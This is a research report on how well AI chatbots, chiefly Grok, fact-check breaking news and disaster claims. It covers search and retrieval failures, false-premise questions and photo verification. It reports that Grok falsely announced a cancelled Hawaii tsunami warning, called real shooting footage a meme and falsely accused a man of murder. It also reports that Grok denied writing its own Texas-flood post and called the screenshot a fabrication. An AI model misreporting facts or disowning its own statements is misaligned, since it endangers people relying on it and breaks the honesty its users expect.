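### How good are the answers?

Grok rarely declines to answer. Of the 24,439 questioned posts that got a reply, it rated 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%. A language model sorted the replies and may have missed some refusals. In a sample of 100, it found one, while two human readers found six and seven. Even a 7% refusal rate would be far too low for the first hour after an explosion, though it may be reasonable for a mixture of politics and sports, where the facts are often available.

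Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and the rest gave no support. Missing sources matter more in an emergency. A user who reads that "reports" confirm a police raid can't tell whether they all came from one radio host.

The best test of accuracy is in the latest version of Renault and colleagues' paper. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that Grok and Perplexity had already answered, choosing between true, false and uncertain. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Because the fact-checkers disagreed about the right answer for many of these posts, Grok's 42% rate of disagreement with them is not an error rate.

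The February version, which used 100 posts, was less favorable to Grok. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers on 54.5% of the posts, significantly below their 64.0% agreement with one another. Over half of Grok's improvement relative to the fact-checkers since then comes from lower agreement among the fact-checkers themselves.

Wack and Warren got higher numbers by comparing Grok with Perplexity. Among the posts that Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But Wack and Warren acknowledge that two chatbots that search the same web can easily make the same mistake. This is especially likely with breaking news, when both may find the same incorrect early story.

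### Do people believe the answers?

Fact-checks by chatbots seem to make people's beliefs more accurate, at least in experiments. Renault and colleagues showed such fact-checks to some of 1,592 Americans. According to the February version of their paper, the fact-checks improved accuracy by about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies.

Republican and Democratic participants responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but there was no such split for Perplexity's. Users who requested fact-checks from Grok were more often Republicans, and those who requested them from Perplexity were more often Democrats. In a disaster, neighbors who read the same correct answer about an evacuation order might not believe it equally.

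Two earlier experiments in the United States and Britain found a different political pattern. They ran in 2020 and 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. Fact-checks labeled as AI-generated generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026). Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation. Attitudes toward AI and particular companies have changed a lot since then, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

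ChatGPT's fact-checks can also reduce trust in accurate headlines, according to an experiment described by PsyPost. Participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true, and some also saw ChatGPT's verdict of "true", "false" or "unsure" on each one.

None of these experiments involved a warning that people had to act on immediately. Someone who can smell smoke might ignore a chatbot's doubts, or might welcome them as a reason to stay home.

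### The cost of doubting a true claim

Of the 19,042 questioned posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. By that measure, a user's doubt about a post was a poor sign that the post was false.

That result depends on Grok's own judgment, but other checks give fairly similar figures. Correcting for Perplexity's disagreements gives 50.2%, plus or minus about four points, and leaving out requests that looked sarcastic gives 53.2%. The share differed little by popularity, at 54.9% in the least-liked fifth of posts and 49.1% in the most-liked fifth. For posts about war and geopolitics, it was 50.8%. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults to guess how often Grok answers "true", the median guess was between 45% and 54%.

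A chatbot that doubted everything would never endorse a false rumor, but on these numbers, about half the posts it doubted would be true. People already lean too far toward doubt. Wack and Warren cite Pfänder and Altay's analysis of 67 experimental papers, which found that people are worse at recognizing true news than false news. They also cite experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims but also made true ones seem less credible.

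How much doubt is too much depends on what a mistake would cost. Take a post warning that a levee has broken upstream. Call the cost of leaving home for nothing C, the loss from staying if the warning is true L, and the chance that it is true p. Leaving makes sense if the expected loss from staying is greater than the cost of going:

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If being caught by the flood would be 20 times as bad as a wasted trip, a family should leave whenever the chance of flooding is above 5%. A warning that is probably false can therefore still be worth acting on. A chatbot that replied only "this is unconfirmed, treat it with caution" would be accurate, but many readers would take it as a reason to stay. In 2010, the Chilean authorities ignored a tsunami report that was also unconfirmed.

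The risks are reversed for a post claiming that the danger has passed. A family should be nearly certain the post is true before going home, because returning too early could be fatal and waiting only means a few more hours in a shelter. It is therefore wrong to apply the same skepticism to every claim, even when the claims are equally likely to be true.

### How much of this applies to disasters?

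Very little of the data comes from disasters, and the posts that do are hard to pick out because Wack and Warren sorted posts into topics by keyword. "Earthquake", "hurricane" and "flood" count toward science, climate and environment, a group of only 322 posts that also covers NASA and solar power. "Wildfire", "tsunami" and "evacuation" are not on any list, so a post with only those words would be among the 41% classed as "other or unclear". The war group has 4,530 posts, but it includes any post that mentions China or sanctions.

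The 51.4% figure therefore doesn't give the chance that a particular flood warning is true. That chance might be higher, because early reports after a disaster tend to be accurate, or lower, if fakes are now common. The times are also uncertain, because volunteers may rate notes faster when many people are watching the same event.

Reports on single events suggest that Grok does worse when news is breaking. Early in the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, many users asked Grok what was real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting answers. Mantzarlis lists errors that Grok stated confidently about the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney, the killing of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis and US strikes on Iran. He thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, but advises against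 trusting it on any single fast-moving story. These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate for breaking news, because a journalist looking for mistakes will not count the correct answers.

Wack and Warren's sample ends on February 28, 2026, the day the United States and Israel launched a large attack on Iran. It therefore includes almost none of the following weeks, when manipulated content spread much more widely than in earlier conflicts, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026).

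Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) reported that X stopped letting free users call on Grok in a thread on March 12, 2026. Subscriptions started at about $8 a month. By October the restriction applied only at times of high demand, according to Wack and Warren. A major disaster is likely to create such demand. Free users could still ask Grok questions in its own tab, within usage limits, but other people reading the thread would no longer see the answers.

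## Finding evidence while the event is still unfolding

A chatbot that replies within a minute has to find its evidence in that time. It writes a search query, chooses where to send it, ranks the results, works out how old they are and combines them into an answer. This process works well for news that journalists have already covered, but each step can go wrong while an event is still unfolding.

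### How well search works on ordinary news

The best measurements come from the February 2026 BBC News test by Suzgun and colleagues. The test used 25 questions a day from each of six BBC services, all about specific details such as a figure, a place or a quotation.

| Model | Correct, all six services | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
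| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

A Gemini 3 Flash user would have encountered an error about once every 22 questions, and a GPT-5 user about once every 7. Gemini 3 Flash also generated the questions, so its tiny lead over Grok 4 means little.

The chatbots did worse without multiple-choice options. When the team removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell least for Gemini 3 Pro, by about 11 points, and most for GPT-4o mini, by about 22. The grading rules counted replies such as "I could not find this" as wrong, which is fair when the BBC has published the answer. But in the first hour of a disaster, that reply may be the best one available, so tuning a chatbot to score well on such tests could make it worse in emergencies.

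Human graders have also found many problems in free-form answers. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 answers, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and factual errors 20%.

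Switching off search in the BBC test lowered the chatbots' scores on the US and Canada questions by 31 to 46 points. Grok 4 missed fewer than one of the 25 daily questions with search and about 12 without it.

The researchers then had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the search had found nothing useful, and in another 33% it had found a page on the right topic but with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. All three models agreed on the cause of only just over half of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but failed retrieval was by far the most common cause.

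AI companies have since replaced all these models, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on their successors. The closest later results come from a Forum AI study of different questions, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Elections are more contentious than the location of a flood, so this does not show that chatbots got worse between February and May.

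The facts in a BBC story are also much easier to find than the first facts about a disaster, partly because other outlets usually carry them too. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, yet they got 90% and 85% of the questions right from other pages. An hour after an explosion, there may be one relevant page or none. The reported facts may also change before the next search, whereas each BBC question had one fixed answer.

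### Forming the query

A search query has to match the words on the relevant page, and those words keep changing during a new event. On July 29, 2025, an earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula and sent a tsunami across the Pacific. In its bulletins for Hawaii, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) first put the magnitude at 8.0, then at 8.7, and then at 8.8 in its seventh message, so an exact search for "magnitude 8.8" would have missed the first six.

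The query also has to name the right place, which worried people often leave out. A separate US office, the National Tsunami Warning Center (2025), was sending numbered messages to Alaska and the West Coast. Both offices issued a "Tsunami Message Number 4" about the same earthquake, so a Honolulu resident who got the wrong one would have read a genuine, current warning for another coast.

In the BBC test, search failed most often on local details. Suzgun and colleagues found that outright failures clustered around small places and people whom few outlets cover. Most disasters begin as local stories with little coverage.

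All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other services. The models wrote and understood Hindi well, but their searches often turned up English pages with different facts. For example, when asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, the chatbots gave the 10–12% found in English sources instead of the 7% in the BBC Hindi article. In answers to Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

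Part of the gap may come from the test itself. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favored English results, and BBC Hindi ran more of the local stories that chatbots handle poorly in any language. Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish came within about 2 points of English, so asking in a language other than English does not fully explain the gap. Still, a villager who asks in Hindi about a flooded road faces both the disadvantage of using Hindi and the difficulty chatbots have with local news.

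The user's own assumptions also enter the query, and a subtle false detail in the question cut accuracy sharply in the same study.

### Choosing where to search

A chatbot can look for emergency information in a live social feed, on news sites or in an official alert feed.

| Source | Speed | Coverage | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live social feed | Seconds | Anything a bystander notices and posts | Rumors, copies, fakes and jokes |
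| News sites | Minutes to hours | Events that editors notice and can reach | Early mistakes that spread between outlets; old text under a new headline |
| Official alert feed | Minutes, if instruments detect the hazard | Only the agency's own hazards and area | Preliminary figures, excessive caution, gaps between agencies |

This comparison rests on individual cases, since the studies here did not measure error rates for all three on the same event.

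Social feeds are the fastest and broadest source of evidence. Twitter users in Chile reported a tsunami in 2010 that the authorities ignored, and Beaty notes that live posts have helped responders find stranded people and map damage. But within minutes of the July 2025 tsunami alerts, feeds filled with AI-generated videos of giant waves, many of which drew millions of views.

Official feeds can be fast too. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued a tsunami watch for Hawaii eight minutes after the earthquake. It first estimated the magnitude at 8.0, when the earthquake was actually an 8.8, which releases about 16 times as much energy. But the center correctly warned that a destructive tsunami was possible.

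Some experts think the later warning went too far. Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, argues that poorly matched emergency communication, not big waves, overwhelmed the state. The highest reading in the center's messages up to 9:27 p.m. was 5.7 feet above normal sea level, at Kahului on Maui. The criticism is reasonable in hindsight, but a chatbot should not overrule the warning on such grounds while the waves are on their way, because the center itself said in its messages that nobody could predict their height.

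Many emergencies have no alert feed. After a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on September 10, 2025, officials did not name a suspect until two days later, so a search for the suspect's name before then could return only guesses.

The best source depends on the question. An alert feed can show whether a tsunami warning is in force, but a neighbor's post may be the only evidence that a particular street is under water. Chatbots differ in how they choose sources. Suzgun and colleagues compared the published instructions for Grok and Claude as of late 2025 and early 2026. Grok's instructions encouraged wide searches of X, including for fast-moving events. Claude's instructions gave a date after which its knowledge might be out of date and told it to direct users to web search. The researchers cannot tell how much these instructions affected accuracy.

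Copyright also affects what a chatbot can find. The BBC tries to keep AI companies from copying its pages without permission. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while three of the other models cited it in 0.2% or fewer. The researchers suspect that this partly reflects how strictly each company obeys these restrictions. Other outlets will cover a world story, but if the only newspaper in a flooded county blocks chatbots, they may not find its reporting during the flood.

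### Ranking when there is little to rank

Search engines usually favor reputable pages with many links from other sites. A page about something that happened ten minutes ago has had no time to collect links. Social networks can rank posts by popularity instead, but popularity is a poor guide to accuracy in the first hours. In Zubiaga and colleagues' data, early posts supporting a rumor got far more retweets than posts denying it, so a chatbot that read only the top results would see mostly posts supporting the rumor.

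Sometimes there is nothing reliable to rank, which search specialists call a data void. The search engine still returns results, and the model still receives text that looks like evidence. If the best result about a factory fire is one neighbor's post, ranking it first does not make it more reliable. The chatbot needs a minimum standard of reliability as well as a ranking, so that it can detect when a search has failed.

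People start making jokes within minutes of an earthquake, when there is still little reliable information to find. In April 2024, Grok turned jokes about a New York earthquake and a solar eclipse into false news stories, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation by Mistaking Jokes for Real News*. Models have improved a great deal since then, but AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* warns that Google's AI summaries may still confuse satire with fact.

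Mistaking real footage for satire can be worse than mistaking satire for real news. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reports that when users asked Grok about an authentic video of the Kirk shooting, it called the clip a "meme edit" and said that Kirk was fine. A chatbot that was quicker to suspect satire would make this mistake more often.

Propagandists can fill a void on purpose by publishing the same false story on many websites. Because few other pages use the same words, a search returns mostly their copies. In September 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots were repeating false claims on controversial topics at nearly double the rate of a year earlier. It blamed the chatbots' growing willingness to answer everything, and noted that they now drew on live web searches that hostile networks sometimes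 seed. After Kirk's death, a Google AI summary allegedly included the claim that he was on a Ukrainian list of enemies. The AI Incident Database's *Google AI* page links that claim to pro-Kremlin propaganda.

More recent results are much better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

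Chatbots may not do as well in the first hour of an attack. The testers chose stories they already knew were false, so someone had already had time to check them. Several chatbots corrected their answers only after the British charity Full Fact had published its fact-checks, and a newly planted story has no fact-checks to counter it.

### Reading dates: the Hawaii tsunami warning

A chatbot can use the right official source and still give a wrong answer if it reads an old notice. The July 2025 tsunami is a useful case because the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center timestamped and numbered its messages to Hawaii's emergency managers.

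| Hawaii time, July 29 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:25 p.m. | Earthquake off Kamchatka |
| 1:33 p.m. | Message 1: tsunami watch, with the first wave possible at 7:17 p.m. |
| 2:17 p.m. | Message 2: watch continues |
| 2:43 p.m. | Message 3: watch becomes a warning, with urgent action advised |
| 3:51 p.m. | Message 4: warning continues, with readings from deep-ocean gauges |
| 8:00 p.m. | Message 7: waves are reaching Hawaii |
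| 10:38 p.m. | Message 10: warning becomes an advisory |

That evening, Grok told X users that the center had canceled the warning at 3:23 p.m. because data showed no significant waves, and that Hawaii was safe. The center had not canceled the warning, which stayed in force for another seven hours. Four minutes after making the claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings covered Hawaii and parts of Alaska. Both replies appear in The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*.

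It is unclear where the false cancellation came from. Grok cited sources for it, but incorrectly. Grok may have picked up a notice for another coast or from an earlier tsunami, or it may have invented the cancellation.

The official messages contained enough information to catch the mistake. The supposed cancellation came almost four hours before the first wave could arrive, so the absence of damage in Hawaii did not confirm it. A warning center can cancel early if instruments at sea detect little, but the 3:51 p.m. message renewed the warning and listed a gauge that had measured a 3-foot wave in the deep ocean, where tsunamis are usually much smaller than at the coast.

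A notice is superseded when the authority that issued it publishes a newer one, but the old notice stays online and still looks official. If a chatbot had found message 2 at 3 p.m., it would have reported that Hawaii was under a watch, 17 minutes after the center had raised the watch to a warning. The answer would have been stale, meaning correct earlier but no longer true. Because the center numbers its messages, a system can avoid this error simply by keeping only the latest message for each coast.

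Letting old alerts expire automatically would be riskier. Each message in the Hawaii warning said the next would come "hourly or sooner", but six of the nine intervals were longer than an hour, and one was 89 minutes. A chatbot that dropped any alert older than an hour would have wrongly treated the warning as over on six occasions.

News pages are harder to date than numbered bulletins because editors often change them in place. Aloha State Daily's *Tsunami warning canceled* (2025) has updates from the night of July 29 and the next morning on one page. The newest, from 10:02 a.m. on July 30, reports the end of the advisory, and the previous night's downgrade appears below it. A chatbot that combined the headline with a July 29 timestamp would give the wrong day for the all-clear.

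An up-to-date warning status may not tell people what they care about most, which is whether they can go home. On Kauai, that depended on the county. The warning center downgraded the tsunami warning at 10:38 p.m., but the county's emergency agency didn't announce the downgrade until 11:15 p.m. Ten minutes later, it added a correction that evacuations were no longer required, according to Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *11:15 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded* (2025). A chatbot that took the 10:38 p.m. downgrade as permission to return would have been guessing.

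People also complained about Google's AI summaries that day. One critic called a summary "dangerously wrong", though the critic had added "+ai" to the search to make it appear. According to The Star, Google replied that its search results update quickly and that it was now showing a dedicated tsunami alert. Displaying the official alert directly avoids the risk that a model will garble it, but the alert still has to be current.

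Date errors may be more common than the reported figure suggests. Suzgun and colleagues classed only 1.8% of wrong answers as confusion about time, but they think the true share is higher. Some chatbots mistook an article's publication date for the date of the event, and the researchers counted many of these mistakes as retrieval errors. The questions also began by stating the day's date, which people in an emergency seldom do.

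### Contradictory answers after the Kirk shooting

Two people can ask the same chatbot about the same event and get conflicting answers. CBS News found ten Grok posts that named the wrong person as Kirk's killer before officials identified a suspect. It also found a dozen posts from the day after the shooting in which Grok said that Kirk was alive. Once officials had named the suspect, Grok told one user that he was a registered Republican and others that he was a nonpartisan voter. Voter records show no party affiliation for him.

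Such contradictions are unsurprising because each question can trigger a new search, a slight change of wording can bring back different pages, and the model's output varies somewhat even when the pages are the same. The chatbot also does not normally check what it has just told other users. A company could make the answers more consistent by keeping one shared, regularly updated record of the main facts of a major event, but any mistake in the record would then reach everyone who asked.

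Training may explain some of the "alive" answers. Everything a model learned about Kirk before September 2025 described a living man, and a model sometimes favors what it learned over what it has just found. In the BBC test, Suzgun and colleagues attributed 8% of errors to this. Online doubts about the death may also have contributed. Shyam Sundar, a Penn State professor, told CBS News that a chatbot may pick up such doubts if enough people are expressing them.

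A chatbot can also give a real person the wrong role in an event. A Google summary wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the person the FBI was looking for. Many accurate articles about the shooting mentioned that person's name close to sentences about the manhunt. Google said its systems might have misread web content or missed context. The error was gone by the next morning.

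In another case, a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto was wrongly accused of murder. Grok called him a registered Democrat from Utah and attributed the accusation to CNN and the New York Times, according to The Star, though neither had made it. An automatic check that the cited article contains the name would have caught this error, and an accusation of murder seems serious enough to justify the extra seconds.

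### Five reports or one report five times

When several sources agree, the chatbot has to decide how much their agreement is worth. Suppose that someone claims a bridge has collapsed, and that similar claims in similar circumstances prove true 10% of the time. The odds are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report of a collapse is three times as likely to appear if the bridge has really fallen as if it has not. Each independent report then triples the odds:

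odds after k independent reports = (1 ÷ 9) × 3^k

To turn odds into a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

| Independent reports | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

If five people each saw the bridge and reported that it had collapsed, the claim is almost certain. But if one person reported the collapse and four websites copied the report without checking it, there is only one piece of evidence, and the probability that the claim is true is 25%. A chatbot that counted the five pages separately would badly overestimate that probability.

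Most real cases fall in between, because a good newsroom rejects some false claims before repeating them. If each of the four copies had passed a light check that raised the odds by half, the probability would be 63%. But people who report separately can still make the same mistake. Several Lakemba residents might each have seen police and wrongly concluded that a raid was under way.

Something like this seems to have happened in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. A false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's account on X wrote that "multiple credible reports" confirmed it. If those reports relied on the same flight data, Perplexity should have counted them as one source.

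A chatbot can find copied reports by following links back to the earliest post, looking for identical wording or pictures, and checking whether each article relies on its own witness or document. This takes longer than counting search results, and some articles do not cite a source. When the origin is unknown, it is safer to treat similar reports as copies, though this will sometimes delay recognizing a true claim.

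Chatbots can add misleading evidence while an event is unfolding. After the Kirk shooting, Grok produced "enhanced" versions of the FBI's photographs of the suspect. A Utah sheriff's office reposted one and later added that it appeared to be AI-enhanced, CBS News reports. Until then, people looking for official confirmation of the suspect's appearance could have found the altered image on the sheriff's office's account.

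A long list of links doesn't prove that the sources are independent or that the answer is right. In the BBC test, GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth of the six models in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 85% and ranked third. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between citation rate and accuracy across the models, but six models are too few to rule one out.

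### Rating how plausible a report is

The bridge calculation started from a 10% chance, and a real system needs a way to choose that number. A collapse is much more likely near the center of a strong earthquake than 500 miles away. In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) had a language model make this kind of judgment for individual posts.

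The researchers used more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021. A small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, first sorted the posts by subject, such as injured people or damaged buildings. It then received each post with estimates from PAGER, a US government system that quickly calculates an earthquake's likely shaking, deaths and losses. The model rated how well the post fitted these estimates, from 1 (implausible) to 5 (highly plausible), and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. It did this three times with different amounts of randomness, and they averaged the results.

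The two scores divide posts into four groups. A plausible post with low confidence might describe a new development that someone should verify. An implausible post with high confidence might be a rumor, or it might describe something that the estimates missed. The system then writes a separate summary for each group, so that emergency staff don't get solid and doubtful claims mixed in one report.

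Douglas and colleagues showed that the model gave different posts different plausibility scores, but they did not check whether posts rated plausible were more often true. They measured the spread of the scores in bits, where 0 means that every post got the same score and 2.32 means that all five scores were equally common. The values for the six earthquakes ranged from 0.89 to 1.82, and random scoring would have produced a higher value. The researchers acknowledge that the model tended to be overconfident, with many ratings at 100% confidence.

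Regional damage estimates can mislead a model that uses them to judge whether a report is plausible. In March 2025, an earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise building in Bangkok, while most of the city suffered little structural damage. A model that relied on regional estimates might have rated the first reports of the collapse implausible, although they were true and extremely important.

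A low rating should therefore lower the starting odds without ruling the claim out. If the model had given the Bangkok collapse a 1% chance, five independent reports of the same strength as before would have raised that to 71%, while five copies of one report would have raised it only to 3%.

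## Questions with false premises and misattributed images

People often repeat a rumor while asking about it. Someone who types "Why did the dam fail?" instead of "Has the dam failed?" has assumed that it did. If the dam is intact, their question contains a false premise, an untrue claim treated as settled. A search based on that question will also tend to find posts saying that the dam failed. A picture with the wrong caption misleads a chatbot in a similar way, because the user supplies a mistaken account along with the image.

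### One wrong detail

Suzgun and colleagues measured the effect by altering one detail in real news questions, such as the person involved or the date. They left Gemini 3 Flash out of this test because it wrote the altered questions, along with the much weaker GPT-4o mini. The other four chatbots each answered 100 questions from four days of BBC news about the United States and Canada. To the usual five answer options, the researchers added a sixth, such as "insufficient information to answer".

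On normal questions from those days, the four chatbots got 88–96% right. On the altered ones, they got 19–70%.

| Model | Noticed the false detail | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

One question concerned an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, California, in February 2026. The BBC had described the nine people who died as six friends, including two sisters, and three mountain guides. The altered question asked who the six survivors were. One option repeated the description of the dead, so a model that found the right article and matched the wording would choose it. The correct choice was "insufficient information". A model could also have found the problem by counting, because each of the five specific options described nine people, not six.

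Flagging a false detail and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Grok 4 flagged the false detail in 59 questions but answered 70 correctly, so it got at least 11 right without flagging anything. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged it in 78 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so it chose a wrong option at least 32 times after flagging the problem. Suzgun and colleagues think that Grok's searches often found the correct facts even when it didn't flag the false detail. They suggest that Claude either failed to find the correct alternative or picked the wrong option anyway.

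However, the scores are weak evidence that Grok worked out the truth. The researchers describe accuracy on this test as a matter of abstention, or declining to give a verdict. A program that always chose the last option would have scored close to 100% without knowing any news, so Grok may just have chosen that option more readily. In an ordinary chat, Claude's behavior could be more useful, because pointing out the false detail warns the user even if the rest of the reply is wrong.

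GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. One question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 gave the son's name, cited two pages about him, and did not mention that he was alive. After a mass shooting, a reply like that could leave someone believing that the wrong person was dead.

The size of the drop may differ in everyday use. A language model designed the questions to mislead, and all of them were multiple choice and in English. A frightened person's mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. The researchers call the results "suggestive probes" rather than a measure of routine behavior.

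### Old falsehoods are easier than new ones

Newer chatbots did well on false premises in the NPR and NewsGuard test that Huo describes. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The testers wrote two questions about each, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 questions.

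The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. All the chatbots and Google's AI summary corrected the premise.

The chatbots did better than ordinary search engines, even though the scoring favored them less. A page of search results passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood. Among the AI summaries shown above search results, Google's debunked the stories most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's mostly failed.

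Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers gave useful context. Some did contain a warning, but readers could easily miss it. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never reported it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

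NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story, but in the first hour after the monastery was hit, a search might have found only Russia and Ukraine accusing each other. Huo also reports research by Morgan Wack and others, who found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. They also found that adding fact-checks to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers, but this takes far too long to help during an emergency.

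A new premise is also harder to reject because it may be true, unlike the stories in the NPR test, which were all false. In the first hour, the chatbot often has grounds to say only that the question assumes something nobody has confirmed.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. During an emergency, a second search may also find newer reports. But a chatbot can also change its answer without good reason when a user pushes back because they dislike it.

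### Who was to blame for the Texas floods?

Flash floods in central Texas killed at least 120 people in July 2025. On July 5, while searches continued, Grok wrote on X that President Trump's cuts to the national weather agencies were to blame. It wrote that the cuts had reduced the agencies' funding by about 30% and staff by 17%, "impairing forecast accuracy".

Users accused Grok of jumping to conclusions and of being "woke". Grok then denied having written the post and called the screenshot a fabrication. It repeated the two figures, but now wrote that no evidence directly tied the cuts to the deaths. On July 9, ChatGPT answered "no" to a yes-or-no question about whether the staffing cuts had led to the deaths, and cited PolitiFact and the Associated Press.

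A question about whom to blame assumes that somebody is to blame, while a yes-or-no question pushes the chatbot toward a definite answer. Both kinds of question combine three issues: whether the government made the cuts, whether the cuts made the forecasts worse, and whether better forecasts would have saved lives. Grok's figures were relevant only to the first issue. Its second answer, that no evidence yet linked the cuts to the deaths, was the most defensible of the three answers.

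The comparison was uncontrolled because ChatGPT answered four days after Grok, when journalists had examined the claim. ChatGPT's different answer may therefore have had little to do with the phrasing. Grok's reversal is more informative because Grok changed its conclusion after criticism while citing the same figures.

### When and where was this taken?

When a user attaches a picture and asks "Is this real?", the question can mean several things. The picture may be a real photograph, but from another country or from ten years ago. It may also be AI-generated but show an event that did happen.

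A chatbot can usually recognize what a photograph shows, such as muddy water and piled-up cars, but many floods look alike. Signs, license plates and buildings can identify the place, but the scene often contains no clue to the year. In June 2025, Grok wrongly told users that recent pictures of National Guard members sleeping on the floor of a federal building in Los Angeles came from Afghanistan in 2021.

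*NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) found that five small open-weight models were worse at identifying when *New York Times* photographs were taken than where. Without outside evidence, the models got the location exactly right for 16–33% of the photographs but the date for only 1–3%. When the researchers added the three most relevant articles from a large news archive, the best results rose to 36% for location and 5% for date. Larger commercial models may do better, but a news archive offers little help with an event that began an hour ago.

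CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes similar trouble in a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In the summer of 2025, the center showed seven chatbots ten real news photographs and asked for the place, date and photographer. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct. Asking for the photographer was harsh, because someone asking about a flood seldom needs the name, but the chatbots also did worse on dates than on places.

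The test also showed why the chatbots failed. Most described the photograph in words and then searched for those words. One OpenAI model attributed a photograph of a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco to the war in Ukraine, because its description, "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen", fitted pictures of both. Perplexity correctly identified a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain, from a license plate, the architecture and the color of the water. Grok found many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

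### Reverse image search, geolocation and provenance

Reverse image search compares pictures directly instead of matching words. The search engine turns the picture's colors, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint, then looks for other copies online. If it finds a copy from 2019, the picture cannot show this morning's flood.

A search that finds no copy is much weaker evidence, because a bystander's new photograph will not have any. Tonglet and colleagues note that these searches often return nothing. In the Tow Center test, GPT-5 said that a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza was AI-generated, partly because its search had not found the image in reputable outlets.

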